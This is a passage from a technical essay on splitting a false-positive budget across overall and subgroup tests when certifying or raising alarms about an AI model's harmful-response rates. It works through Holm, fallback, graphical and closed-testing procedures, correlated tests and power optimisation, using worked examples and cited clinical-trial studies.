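The fallback procedure also wastes the last test's share, because no later test can receive it. If the overall p-value had been 0.045, fallback would still have tested it at 0.025 and not set off the overall alarm, even though the alarms for both languages had sounded. Holm's procedure would have tested it last, at the full 5%, and set off all three alarms.

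Graphical procedures, which Bretz and colleagues introduced in 2009, let the evaluator decide where each share goes. Each hypothesis is a point with a starting share. Arrows between the points carry weights, and the weights on the arrows leaving any point add up to at most 1. When the evaluator rejects hypothesis j, each remaining hypothesis k receives j's share multiplied by the weight on the arrow from j to k. The evaluator then deletes j and reconnects the arrows that ran through it, giving the arrow from i to k a new weight:

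new g(i→k) = [g(i→k) + g(i→j) × g(j→k)] / [1 − g(i→j) × g(j→i)]

The second term in the numerator is the weight that previously passed from i to k through j. The denominator corrects for weight that would have passed from i to j and back to i.

Suppose the starting shares are again 0.025 for the overall test and 0.0125 for each language. When a language's alarm sounds, three-quarters of its share goes to the other language and a quarter to the overall test. If the overall alarm sounded, half of its share would go to each language. The alarm for A sounds at 0.0125. B then has 0.0125 + 0.75 × 0.0125, or 0.0219, which is enough for its p-value of 0.020. The new weight on the arrow from B to the overall test is (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.75 × 0.75) = 1, so all of B's share goes to the overall test, which runs at 0.05. Its p-value is 0.060, so its alarm does not sound. If only half of each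 language's share had gone to the other, B would have had 0.0188 and its alarm would not have sounded.

The table shows the highest level that each test reaches under each rule.

| Rule | Overall (p = 0.060) | A (p = 0.011) | B (p = 0.020) | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Bonferroni | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | A |
| Weighted Bonferroni, half to overall | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | A |
| Holm | 0.05 | 0.0167 | 0.025 | A and B |
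| Fixed sequence: overall, A, B | 0.05 | Not tested | Not tested | None |
| Fixed sequence: A, B, overall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A and B |
| Fallback: overall, A, B | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | A and B |
| Fallback: overall, B, A | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | A |
| Graph, languages exchange three-quarters | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0219 | A and B |
| Graph, languages exchange half | 0.0313 | 0.0125 | 0.0188 | A |

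All the other rules are special cases of the graph. A fixed sequence puts the whole budget on the first point and links the points in a chain. Holm's procedure gives every point the same share and passes each point's share in equal parts to all the others.

gMCPLite's *Graphical testing for group sequential design*, a guide to a software package for clinical trials, works through a graph with overall and subgroup hypotheses for three outcomes. The budget is 2.5%. For overall survival, the subgroup and the full population start with 1% each. If the subgroup test rejects, its 1% passes to the full population, which then runs at 2%. If that test also rejects, the 2% divides equally between the subgroup and full-population tests for the next outcome, the time until the disease progresses. For this outcome, the subgroup starts with 0.4% and the full population with nothing, so the full-population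 test can't succeed until another test passes it a share. The guide calls some of its own choices arbitrary and advises trial designers to think theirs through.

A share that arrives late can also change the verdict on an earlier result. The guide calls this "time travel" and notes that the error rate is still controlled. In an AI evaluation, a language that narrowly failed in March could pass in April without any new data, if a slower test of another language then rejected its null hypothesis and the planned graph sent that test's share back to the first language's test.

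*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a graph to a language model that answers questions on its own when it is confident, searches documents when it isn't, and gives no answer if it is still too uncertain. Two thresholds control these choices. Each pair of thresholds on a grid has its own null hypothesis, that the error rate among the answers given exceeds a limit. The researchers use 40% of their calibration data to pick a promising starting pair, which gets the whole budget. Each time a pair passes its test, its share goes to the two neighbouring pairs that are slightly more permissive.

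Splitting the budget evenly at each step would favour the middle of the grid. After two steps, the middle of the three reachable pairs would get half the budget, because two routes lead to it, and the outer two would get a quarter each. Jia and colleagues choose weights that give each pair a third. They report that their method answered more questions than a Bonferroni correction at the same error limits. When a threshold pair has to meet both an error limit and a limit on document searches, they use the larger of the two p-values. This is the intersection-union test again, so each requirement can be tested at the full level.

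*StepCOPS* applies its procedure to configurations and *BalanceRAG* to threshold pairs, but an evaluator could apply the same procedures to subgroups of test cases, such as languages or kinds of attack.

### Why passing on shares is valid

A single principle, closed testing, justifies all these rules. Bowers, Kim and Chen (2026), in *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order*, trace it to work by Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel in 1976. The evaluator tests each of the three null hypotheses and every combination of them at the 5% level. The null hypothesis for a combination is that all its members are true. The evaluator may reject an individual hypothesis only after rejecting every combination that contains it.

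This gives strong control because one combination on the list contains exactly the true null hypotheses. The evaluator doesn't know which combination this is, but the test of that combination wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. A false positive about any individual hypothesis requires that test to reject. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore at most 5%, whichever hypotheses are true.

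Three hypotheses make seven combinations, counting the single ones. The table tests each combination with an equal Bonferroni split among its members.

| Null hypotheses assumed true together | Smallest p-value | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, A and B | 0.011 | 0.0167 | Reject |
| Overall and A | 0.011 | 0.025 | Reject |
| Overall and B | 0.020 | 0.025 | Reject |
| A and B | 0.011 | 0.025 | Reject |
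| Overall | 0.060 | 0.05 | Don't reject |
| A | 0.011 | 0.05 | Reject |
| B | 0.020 | 0.05 | Reject |

The test rejects all four combinations that contain A and all four that contain B. The alarms for A and B sound and the overall alarm doesn't, which is the same result as under Holm's procedure. Shihab and colleagues describe Holm's procedure as a shortcut for this kind of closed test. It avoids testing each of the almost 17 million combinations that their 24 configurations would form.

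Each of the other rules divides the 5% differently within the combinations. A fixed sequence gives all of it to the member that comes first. With the overall test first, the top row depends only on that test's p-value of 0.060, which is above 0.05, so the evaluator can't reject that combination or anything else. An evaluator can also replace Bonferroni with a sharper test of each combination, such as one that accounts for the overlap between tests.

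For one overall hypothesis and one subgroup hypothesis, closed testing needs only three tests, one for the joint hypothesis and one for each of the two separately. Shentu and colleagues state that each test must have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its hypothesis.

Closed testing also explains why a test can pass on its share of the budget only if it rejects its null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is false, rejecting it isn't a false positive. If it is true, the evaluator has already made a false positive, and further ones don't add to the family-wise error rate. But if the test doesn't reject its null hypothesis, that hypothesis may be true, and the test has already had a chance to give a false positive. Passing on its share would use the same part of the budget twice.

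An evaluator can make the same mistake by giving a test's full share to each of the tests that follow it, instead of dividing the share among them. The earlier example of weak control had this flaw, because a rejection in the combined test at 5% allowed every language to be tested at 5%. If an overall test rejects at 5% and A and B come next, the evaluator has to divide that 5% between them, for example as 2.5% each.

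Bowers and colleagues faced a related problem in policy experiments, where they test whether a programme worked anywhere, then in which groups of sites, and then in which individual sites. They follow each branch only while the tests keep rejecting. This stopping rule is enough for weak control, but strong control needs more. In August 2026 they withdrew a theorem that claimed strong control for trees with some branches pruned, after an anonymous referee showed that it was false. A counterexample met all the theorem's conditions but had a family-wise error rate of 6.3% with a budget of 5%. They also withdrew their claim that 25 education trials needed no adjustment, and the corrected calculation shows that all 25 need it at the effect size the researchers use for planning. When the testing order branches, a sensible order is therefore not enough to justify running each test at the full level.

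The overall certificate needs no share of the budget if every language is certified to the same limit and the languages together cover every prompt. The overall rate is then a weighted average of the language rates, so it is within the limit if they all are. The overall certificate can therefore be false only if a language certificate is false.

### How many test cases a share requires

A test given a smaller share of the false-positive budget needs a larger sample, and a medical AI study shows how quickly this requirement rules out a subgroup claim. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, certify systems that read medical images and recommend an action. They count an error as severe when the system recommends a harmful action for a patient with a serious disease, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. In their skin-image data, the serious diseases are melanoma, with 302 test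 cases, and squamous-cell carcinoma, with only 42.

The system has 336 candidate settings, or policies. For each policy, the researchers test whether its list of possible diagnoses includes the correct one often enough. They also run three tests of whether severe errors stay within a limit, one each for all serious cases, melanoma cases and squamous-cell cases. With four tests per policy, there are 1,344 in total, so an equal split of a 5% budget gives each test about 0.0037%. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests to at most 5%, so the researchers can choose the best of the passing policies without a further correction.

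With a limit of 5% for severe errors, the overall claim and the melanoma claim passed. Li and Yu refused the squamous-cell claim because the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%, even though the system had made no severe errors in the 42 cases. The refusal doesn't undo the overall certificate, because each claim has its own share of the false-positive budget. But the overall certificate gives little assurance about patients with squamous-cell carcinoma, who make up only 12% of the serious cases. If the system made no errors on melanoma, its squamous-cell error rate could reach 41% before the overall rate exceeded 5%.

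The number of cases needed for a certificate is easiest to calculate when there are no errors. Call the limit δ and the test's share of the budget η. If the true error rate is exactly δ, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − δ)^n. The evaluator can certify only if this chance is no larger than the share:

(1 − δ)^n ≤ η

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − δ), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

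n ≥ ln(η) / ln(1 − δ)

For a limit of 5% and an undivided budget of 5%, this is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 cases. The next table gives the minimum number of cases for other limits and shares.

| Share of a 5% budget | 1% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole budget (0.05) | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| One of six equal shares (0.0083) | 477 | 94 | 46 |
| One of 1,344 equal shares (0.000037) | 1,015 | 199 | 97 |

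The minimum number of cases grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Dividing the budget by six multiplies the required cases by 1.6, and dividing it by 1,344 multiplies them by only about 3.4. At a 5% limit, each tenfold cut in a test's share of the budget adds about 45 cases.

No division of the budget could have certified the squamous-cell claim with 42 cases, because certification requires 59 even with the whole 5% budget. When n cases produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − η^(1/n), where η is the share of the budget given to the claim. For 42 cases, the bound is 21.6% with the actual share and 6.9% with the undivided budget. Li and Yu found that correcting only for the number of policies would have lowered the bound to 18.9%. Since the evaluator knows the subgroup sizes before testing, it can identify claims that can't pass and either collect more cases or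 leave those claims out of the plan.

The choice of shares could have mattered in a second dataset, of eye images. The system made no severe errors in 65 serious cases, and the upper bound was 13.2%. The p-value against a 5% limit is 0.95^65, or 3.6%. That would be low enough if the claim had the whole 5% budget, but if the budget were divided, the claim would need more than 70% of it.

Assuming zero errors is also optimistic. A system with a true severe-error rate of 1% is well within a 5% limit, but has only a 14% chance of completing 199 cases without an error. Larger samples allow a few errors, and the test's share of the false-positive budget determines how many. With 302 melanoma cases and a share of 0.000037, the test allows at most two errors, and a system with a true rate of 1% would pass about 42% of the time. With the full 5% false-positive budget, the test would allow eight errors,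 and the same system would almost always pass.

Most of this loss comes from testing 336 policies. If the researchers had used separate data to choose one policy beforehand, they could have divided the 5% among only four tests, at 1.25% each. The melanoma test would then have allowed six errors, and a system with a true error rate of 1% would have passed about 97% of the time. Changing the four tests would help much less. A policy must pass both the diagnosis test and the overall error test to earn the overall certificate, so by the intersection-union argument these two could use the same share. That would reduce the minimum number of cases from 199 to 194.

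Cutting the list of policies also has a drawback, because it can remove one that makes fewer severe errors. On chest X-rays, Li and Yu started with 2,394 policies and needed 1,233 serious cases without an error to certify a 1% limit. Keeping only one policy reduced this to 459, still more than the 366 cases they had. But the policy they kept made four severe errors in those 366 cases, while the one they selected from the full list made two.

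## What does the overlap between a subgroup and the whole sample allow?

In the running example, the subgroup's 400 prompts are also among the 2,000 in the overall test. If chance makes the model look worse on those 400, both measured rates go up, so the two tests tend to give false alarms together. Splitting the 5% equally doesn't account for this, so it is slightly too strict. An evaluator who accounts for the overlap can let the two tests' false-positive rates add up to slightly more than 5% and still keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 5%.

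### The correlation between the two tests

The evaluator first expresses each result as a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds the limit. At the 10% limit, the subgroup should produce 40 harmful responses on average and the other 1,600 prompts should produce 160. Let D be the subgroup's excess over 40, E the excess over 160 on the other prompts, and σ² = 0.10 × 0.90 the variance from a single prompt. Then

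z(subgroup) = D / (σ√400)

z(overall) = (D + E) / (σ√2,000)

D and E come from different prompts, so they are independent if the prompts are. The z-scores are related only through D, which has a variance of 400σ². Their correlation is therefore

400σ² / (σ√400 × σ√2,000) = √(400/2,000) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

In general, the correlation between the subgroup and overall z-scores is √r, where r is the subgroup's share of the sample. *Consistency‐Based Approach to Adjust for Multiplicity in Confirmatory Subgroup Analysis* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the overall z-score as √r times the subgroup's z-score plus √(1 − r) times the z-score for the rest of the sample. With the expected counts, the subgroup is 2.00 standard errors above the limit and the other prompts are 1.00 above, so the overall z-score is 0.447 × 2.00 + 0.894 × 1.00 = 1.79, as found earlier.

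*A unified framework for weighted parametric group sequential design (WPGSD)* (Anderson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the correlation between two groups' test statistics as the number of shared cases divided by the square root of the product of the group sizes. If 400 prompts are in one language, 500 use one kind of attack and 100 are in both groups, the correlation is 100/√(400 × 500), or 0.22. The correlation is zero for two languages with no prompts in common.

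### Shares that add up to more than the budget

The chance of at least one false alarm is the sum of the two shares minus the chance that both tests give one. An equal split leaves out the subtraction. The exact condition is

1 − Φ(z₁, z₂; √r) = α

Here z₁ and z₂ are the critical values, the z-scores at which the overall and subgroup tests reject. Φ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation √r fall below z₁ and z₂ respectively.

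Song and Chi used this correlation in 2007 to test a subgroup chosen in advance. Spiessens and Debois showed in *Adjusted significance levels for subgroup analyses in clinical trials* (2010) that the calculation is the same as for a trial that analyses its data partway through and again at the end. The subgroup corresponds to the early data, so trial statisticians can use their existing software. The correction works even if nobody knows the subgroup's size until the trial ends.

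In the running example, the condition allows 2.72% for each test, or 5.44% in total. The two tests give false alarms together 0.44% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 5%. If the tests were independent, this overlap would occur only 0.07% of the time. In a published case from Shentu and colleagues, the budget is 0.025 and the subgroup has half the information. The overall test can use 0.0033 and the subgroup test 0.0236, even though these shares add up to 0.0269.

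The condition covers the case where both null hypotheses are true. If only one is true, the false-positive risk is limited to that test's share, which is below 5%. Once either test rejects, the other can run at the full 5%, as in Holm's procedure, so the overlap helps only with the first rejection.

The gain is small. Raising each share from 2.5% to 2.72% increases power from 43% to 45% for the overall test and from 52% to 53% for the subgroup test. The number of harmful responses needed for an overall alarm falls from 227 to 226, and the number for a subgroup alarm stays at 52. The total increase in the shares is even smaller with an unequal split, where 4% and 1% become 4.23% and 1.06%.

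The next table shows how the gain depends on the subgroup's size, for a 5% budget and two equal shares. The last column gives the reduction in the sample size required for a test to have 90% power.

| Subgroup share | Correlation | Level for each test | Sum of the levels | Prompts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 2.59% | 5.19% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 2.72% | 5.44% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 3.04% | 6.08% | 5% |
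| 80% | 0.89 | 3.58% | 7.17% | 10% |

The correction therefore helps least in small subgroups, where power is usually lowest. *Multiplicity for a Group Sequential Trial with Biomarker Subpopulations* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calculates the gain for a hypothetical cancer trial with about 60% of its patients in the subgroup. Each share rises from 1.25% to 1.53%, and power rises from 90% to about 91.4%. Alternatively, the trial could keep 90% power and enrol 688 patients instead of 721, which would save $3.3 million at an assumed $100,000 per patient. Most AI evaluators can add 2% more prompts at very little cost, so the correction matters mainly when each case is expensive, for example when an expert has to score it.

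The gain can be larger when many tests overlap. Anderson and colleagues describe a design with several treatment arms and patient populations, in which accounting for every correlation raises the significance levels by 55%.

### Unequal variances

The √r formula assumes that individual results vary equally in the subgroup and the whole sample. The variance of yes-or-no scores depends on their rate, so they meet this assumption when both true rates are exactly at the same limit, but not when the limits differ. With a 5% limit in the subgroup and 10% overall, the standard deviation per prompt is 0.218 in the subgroup and 0.3 overall. Graf, Wassmer and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses*, multiply √r by the ratio of the subgroup's standard deviation to the overall one, which here lowers the correlation from 0.45 to 0.32.

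Severity scores, such as a harm rating from 0 to 100, can vary more in some groups than in others even when the limits are the same. In Graf and colleagues' simulations, assuming equal variances sometimes raised the family-wise error rate above the budget. With adequate samples, the excess was substantial only when the groups' average outcomes differed by more than a standard deviation.

An evaluator who doesn't trust the estimated correlation can use the Šidák correction, which sets each of K levels at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K). For two tests, each level is 2.53%. Graf and colleagues note that the correction remains valid for nested groups because their test results are positively related. It gives up most of the gain from the overlap, but in the running example this lowers power by only about a percentage point.

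### Oversampled subgroups

An evaluator may deliberately sample more of a small subgroup to get a more precise result for it. Suppose the subgroup makes up 20% of the model's use but supplies 1,000 of the 2,000 test prompts. With true rates of 13% in the subgroup and 10.75% elsewhere, the raw overall rate would average 11.9%, although the rate in use is 11.2%. The evaluator corrects this by weighting the two measured rates by their shares of use:

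overall rate = w × subgroup rate + (1 − w) × rate on the other prompts

with w = 0.2. Let m be the number of subgroup prompts and k the number of other prompts. With equal variances, the subgroup rate has a variance of σ²/m, and its covariance with the overall rate is wσ²/m. Dividing the covariance by the two standard errors gives

correlation = (w/√m) / √(w²/m + (1 − w)²/k)

With proportional sampling, the correlation reduces to √r. With 1,000 prompts in each group, it is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.24. The square of the correlation is the fraction of the overall estimate's variance that comes from the subgroup, which is about 6% here and 20% under proportional sampling.

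With this correlation, two equal shares can be 2.60% each. An evaluator who mistakenly used a correlation of √(1,000/2,000), or 0.71, would set them at 3.04% each, and the true family-wise error rate would be 5.8%.

Oversampling the subgroup affects power much more than the correlation does. With each test run at the 2.5% level, oversampling raises the power of the subgroup test from 52% to 89%. It lowers the power of the overall test from 43% to 34%, because the overall estimate now relies on fewer prompts from the remaining 80% of use.

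Deng and colleagues give an example of a trial in which 30% of the target patients have a biomarker but 50% of the enrolled patients do. They use the enrolled proportion in their calculation, so their overall result describes the trial's mix of patients. Reweighting that result to match the target population would reduce its correlation with the subgroup result from 0.71 to 0.39. Vogel, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints*, use software that calculates the correlations from weights the user enters. They weight by sample proportions, but an evaluator could instead weight each subgroup by its share of use.

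Those shares of use have to be accurate. If the true rates were 30% in the subgroup and 5% elsewhere, the overall rate would be exactly at the 10% limit. An error of 2 percentage points in the subgroup's share would then move the estimated overall rate by 0.5 points, which is large compared with that estimate's standard error of about 0.8 points. With rates of 13% and 10.75%, the same error would move it by less than 0.05 points.

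*Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations* (Luschei and Brannath, 2026) shows that a drug trial can far exceed its target error rate if the analysis treats the number of patients recruited from each group as fixed when it varies by chance. In one simulation, the drug helped one group of patients and harmed another, and the effects cancelled out in both populations tested. The family-wise error rate was 18% to 19%, against a target of 2.5%. The simulated effects were extreme, up to eight times the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

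A simple count of harmful responses in a random sample of prompts avoids this problem because its usual variance formula, p(1 − p)/n for a rate p, already includes the chance variation in how many prompts come from each group. When an analysis needs a correction, Luschei and Brannath recommend a bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates new group sizes and results. In their most extreme simulations, it reduced the average error rate from 31% to 3.4%, still somewhat above the target.

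### What an overall breach implies about the subgroups

Suppose the evaluator sets one 10% limit for the subgroup, for the remaining 1,600 prompts and for the model overall. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the two group rates, at most one group can be within the limit if the model breaches it overall. After an overall alarm, the evaluator can therefore test both groups at the full 5%:

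1. The overall test runs at 5%. Its p-value is 0.037, so the alarm sounds.
2. The subgroup test runs at 5%. Its p-value is 0.023, so this alarm sounds too.
3. The test of the other prompts also runs at 5%. Their rate of 10.75% is one standard error above the limit, with a p-value of 0.16, so there is no alarm.

The total risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%. If the model meets the limit overall, a group's test can give a false alarm only after the overall test has given one. If the model breaches the limit overall, at most one group is within it, and that group's test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

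Statisticians associate this step with Juliet Shaffer, who refined Holm's procedure in 1986 by counting only the null hypotheses that can still be true together. *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives* reaches a similar conclusion for trials that first test whether a treatment's effect differs between men and women. If it does, the effect can be zero in at most one sex, so the separate tests for men and women need no further correction.

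Without this reasoning, we would have to split the 5% evenly between the two groups, at 2.5% each. If the subgroup had produced 51 harmful responses instead of 52, its p-value would have been 0.033, which is low enough for an alarm at 5% but not at 2.5%.

The benefit shrinks quickly with more groups. If six languages cover all the prompts and the overall rate exceeds the limit, up to five languages can still be within it, so each language test can run at 5%/5, or 1%, instead of 5%/6, or 0.83%. Holm's procedure would also test the remaining five languages at 1% after the first language alarm.

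The subgroups must cover every prompt. In the earlier example with languages A and B, the two tests had to divide the 5% after an overall rejection because the breach could have been in a third language. The subgroup limits must also match the overall limit. If the limit were 10% overall but 12% in each group, a model with an 11% rate in every group would breach only the overall limit.

Like any fixed sequence, this procedure stops if its first test doesn't reject. The evaluator can avoid this by running the overall and subgroup tests together at 2.72% each. If either test rejects, the other runs at 5%. The test of the remaining prompts runs at 5% only if the overall test rejects. With the expected counts, the subgroup test rejects first, and the overall test then rejects at 5%. The total false-positive risk remains at most 5%.

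The overall test can also raise an alarm when neither group's test does. With 47 harmful responses in the subgroup and 177 elsewhere, the overall p-value is still 0.037, but the group p-values are 0.12 and 0.08. The evaluator can then report a breach in at least one group but can't say which.

The same reasoning applies to certificates. A model that is within the limit overall must be within it in at least one group, so once the evaluator has certified the model overall, they can test each of the two groups for a certificate at the 5% level.

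Deng and colleagues instead require the groups' results to be consistent. In their example, half the patients are in the subgroup and the false-positive budget is 2.5%. Both tests can run at the full 2.5% if the evaluator accepts two extra conditions. An overall claim requires each group to show more than 59% of the overall effect, and a subgroup claim requires that the treatment doesn't appear to harm the other patients.

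This could suit an overall safety certificate, because it would withhold the certificate from a model that passes on average but barely meets the limit in one group. It is a poor fit for alarms because the second condition, applied directly, would suppress an alarm about one language whenever the model's measured rate on the other prompts was under the limit, which is often the situation a subgroup test is meant to catch.

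## Which division gives the best chance of a true finding?

The best division depends on what the evaluator wants to find. In the running example, the model breaches the 10% limit both overall and in the subgroup, so an alarm from either test would be correct. Moving budget to one test makes its alarm more likely and the other test's alarm less likely.

### What counts as success

The table below compares five splits of the 5% budget. The true overall rate of 11.2% is 1.79 standard errors above the limit. With a 4% share, the overall test rejects when the measured rate is at least 1.75 standard errors above the limit, which gives it 52% power. The subgroup's true rate is 2.00 standard errors above the limit. With a 1% share, the subgroup test rejects when the measured rate is at least 2.33 standard errors above the limit, which gives it 37% power. For now, each test's share stays the same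 regardless of the other test's result.

| Overall share | Subgroup share | Overall alarm | Subgroup alarm | At least one alarm | Both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 56% | 0 | 56% | 0 |
| 4% | 1% | 52% | 37% | 63% | 26% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 43% | 52% | 65% | 30% |
| 1% | 4% | 30% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 64% | 64% | 0 |

An evaluator who will stop a release after any alarm wants the highest any-rejection power, which is the chance of at least one correct alarm. The best split gives about 1.3% to the overall test and 3.7% to the subgroup test. Its power is 66%, less than a percentage point above the even split's. Adding about 30 prompts would raise power by the same amount.

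An evaluator who instead wants the two alarms to be equally likely should give 3.1% to the overall test and 1.9% to the subgroup test, which gives each test 47% power. Among the five splits in the table, the even split is best for an evaluator who needs both alarms, but it produces both only 30% of the time.

If the evaluator only needs to know that something is wrong somewhere, a single test at 5% is better than splitting the budget. The test could combine the z-score for the subgroup with the z-score for the other 1,600 prompts, giving the subgroup twice the weight because its excess is 2.00 standard errors and that of the others is 1.00. This test has 72% power, but an alarm doesn't show which group breaches the limit, and the evaluator would have to guess the two-to-one ratio in advance.

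To see why the optimum lies where it does, consider how much power a test gains from a little more budget. If the true rate is θ standard errors above the limit and the test's critical value is z, each extra unit of significance level adds

exp(θz − θ²/2)

units of power. This is the probability density of the result at the critical value under the true rate, divided by its density there when the rate is exactly at the limit. With 4% on the overall test and 1% on the subgroup test, the formula gives 4.6 and 14.2. Moving 0.1 percentage points of budget to the subgroup therefore costs about 0.5 points of overall power and gains about 1.4 points of subgroup power.

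The two figures are almost equal at the even split, at 6.7 and 6.8, so this split very nearly maximises the expected number of correct alarms. If the evaluator values a subgroup alarm twice as much as an overall one, the best split is 1.5% overall and 3.5% for the subgroup. These shares swap if the overall alarm is worth twice as much.

Maximizing any-rejection power, the chance that at least one test rejects, also requires accounting for how often the other tests miss, because extra power in one test helps only when the others miss. For independent tests, Robertson and Jaki (2025) show in *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule* how to find the best split. For each test, multiply the power gained from a little more budget by the chance that every other test misses. At the best split, this product is the same for all tests.

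The overall and subgroup tests overlap, so in the running example this condition gives shares of about 2% and 3% instead of the optimal 1.3% and 3.7%. Using these shares lowers any-rejection power by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Maximising any-rejection power can leave weaker findings with very little of the budget. In Robertson and Jaki's example from eye-drop trials, three effects are estimated at 4.99, 6.73 and 2.50 standard errors, and the optimal shares of the budget are 34%, 60% and 6%. This division is sensible if one success is enough, but it would be a poor plan for an evaluator who needs to know about each of three languages.

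For correlated tests, Xi and Chen (2024) searched numerically for the shares that maximise the chance of rejecting at least one false null hypothesis, or all of them. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (Spiers, Grayling and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xi and Chen extended this to graphical procedures in two steps. They first choose the starting shares that maximise the chance of at least one correct rejection. Then, for each hypothesis, they suppose it is rejected first and optimise the shares of those that remain, which determines the arrows in the graph.

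Passing on shares makes the starting split less important. Suppose that once either alarm sounds, the other test can run at the full 5%:

| Starting shares (overall, subgroup) | Overall alarm | Subgroup alarm | At least one alarm | Both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 1% | 53% | 51% | 63% | 41% |
| 2.5%, 2.5% | 50% | 56% | 65% | 41% |
| 1%, 4% | 46% | 61% | 66% | 41% |

The chance of both alarms is now almost the same for all three splits, and well above the 30% for the even split with fixed shares. A fixed sequence, in either order, does slightly better, at about 42.5%, because both alarms sound whenever both p-values are below 5%. An evaluator who would otherwise use fixed shares gains more from letting the shares move between tests than from adjusting the split.

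### How the optimum moves with the true rates

If the aim is any-rejection power and a model breaches the limit by the same amount everywhere, the whole budget should go to the overall test, because the overall count contains all the information about the breach. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test of one exact rate against another, no other rule with the same false-positive risk is more likely to reject. If only the subgroup breaches the limit and the other prompts are exactly at it, the whole budget should go to the subgroup test, because the other prompts add only noise.

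For cases in between, suppose the budget is 2.5% and the subgroup supplies half the prompts. The subgroup's true rate is 3 standard errors above the limit, and the excess on the other prompts ranges from the same amount down to zero. The next table gives the best split of the budget with fixed shares.

| Excess on the other prompts, compared with the subgroup | Best shares (overall, subgroup) | Any-rejection power | Power with an even split |
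|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.5%, 0 | 99% | 98% |
| Half | 2.0%, 0.5% | 89% | 89% |
| A quarter | About 0, 2.5% | 85% | 83% |
| None | 0, 2.5% | 85% | 79% |

As the excess on the other prompts falls from a half to a quarter of the subgroup's, the best plan changes from putting most of the budget on the overall test to putting almost all of it on the subgroup test. Few evaluators could predict that ratio so precisely before testing a model. But an even split never has more than 6 points less power than the best plan in this table, while putting the whole budget on the wrong test can lose much more. For example, if the other prompts are exactly at the limit, putting the whole budget on the overall test gives only 56% power.

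Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The Optimal Design of Clinical Trials with Potential Biomarker Effects*, found the same pattern in cancer-trial designs with a false-positive budget of 2.5%. They allowed tests in the whole population and up to two nested subgroups, and optimised both the subgroup sizes and the significance levels. They measured benefit by the reduction in the rate of events such as deaths.

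When they expected a 25% reduction for everyone, the best design tested only the whole population, at the full 2.5%. With a reduction of 20% overall and about 26% in the selected subgroup, the best levels were 1.63% for the whole population and 1.07% for a subgroup with 36.5% of the patients. In their strongest case, the expected reduction was still 20% overall but about 53% and 70% in two subgroups. The whole population then received a level of only 0.19%, and the two subgroups 1.35% and 1.33%. (The levels add up to more than 2.5% because the groups overlap.)

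In a certification test, a developer may instead expect its model to be equally safe everywhere, for example with a harmful-response rate of 8% in every group. By the same Neyman–Pearson argument, no rule then gives a better chance of at least one certificate than a fixed sequence with the overall test first. The model earns the overall certificate about 91% of the time and both certificates about 37% of the time. But if the model is safe overall only because easy prompts outweigh a weak language, testing in this order reveals little about that language.

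### When the true rates are uncertain

An evaluator who can't say which pattern of rates to expect can average over several. Chen and Beckman published an early version of this approach in 2009. Ondra, Jobjörnsson and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Trial Designs for Targeted Therapies*, describe their work as an early use of decision analysis to choose the significance levels. Lu and colleagues use the same general idea. They assign a prior, a probability distribution over the possible effects, and choose the levels that maximise expected power:

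expected power = average over the prior of [1 − Φ(z₁ − θ₁, z₂ − θ₂; √r)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the true overall and subgroup effects, measured in standard errors, and the other symbols mean the same as in the overlap calculation. The term in brackets is the any-rejection power for one pair of effects. Lu and colleagues estimate the average by drawing 10,240 sets of effects from the prior and 20,480 simulated sets of test results.

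A prior with two equally likely possibilities shows the effect of averaging. In the first, the model's rate is 11.2% on all prompts. In the second, the rate is 14% on the subgroup and exactly the 10% limit on the other prompts. The budget is 5%, and the subgroup again has 400 of the 2,000 prompts.

| Overall share | Subgroup share | Power if the breach is everywhere | Power if only the subgroup breaches | Expected power |
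|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 56% | 33% | 44% |
| 4% | 1% | 53% | 68% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 46% | 78% | 62% |
| 1% | 4% | 37% | 82% | 60% |
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 85% | 52% |

An evaluator who knew which possibility was true would put the whole budget on one test. Without that knowledge, an even split is better than giving either test the whole budget, by at least 10 points. The even split is only slightly better than the two uneven splits, so the evaluator can choose sensibly without precise probabilities, as long as both tests get a share.

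Spiers and colleagues show how uncertainty changes a graphical procedure. Their example has one main hypothesis and three secondary ones, with planned power of 90%, 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively, at the full significance level. Success on the main hypothesis is worth 0.4, and each secondary success adds 0.2 only if the main test succeeds.

When the effects were treated as known, the best procedure was a fixed sequence of tests from the highest planned power to the lowest. Its expected value was 0.803, compared with 0.796 for a graph that spread the budget more widely. When each secondary effect could vary independently around its planned value, with a standard deviation of 0.8 standard errors, the graph did better, with an expected value of 0.759 compared with 0.742 for the fixed sequence.

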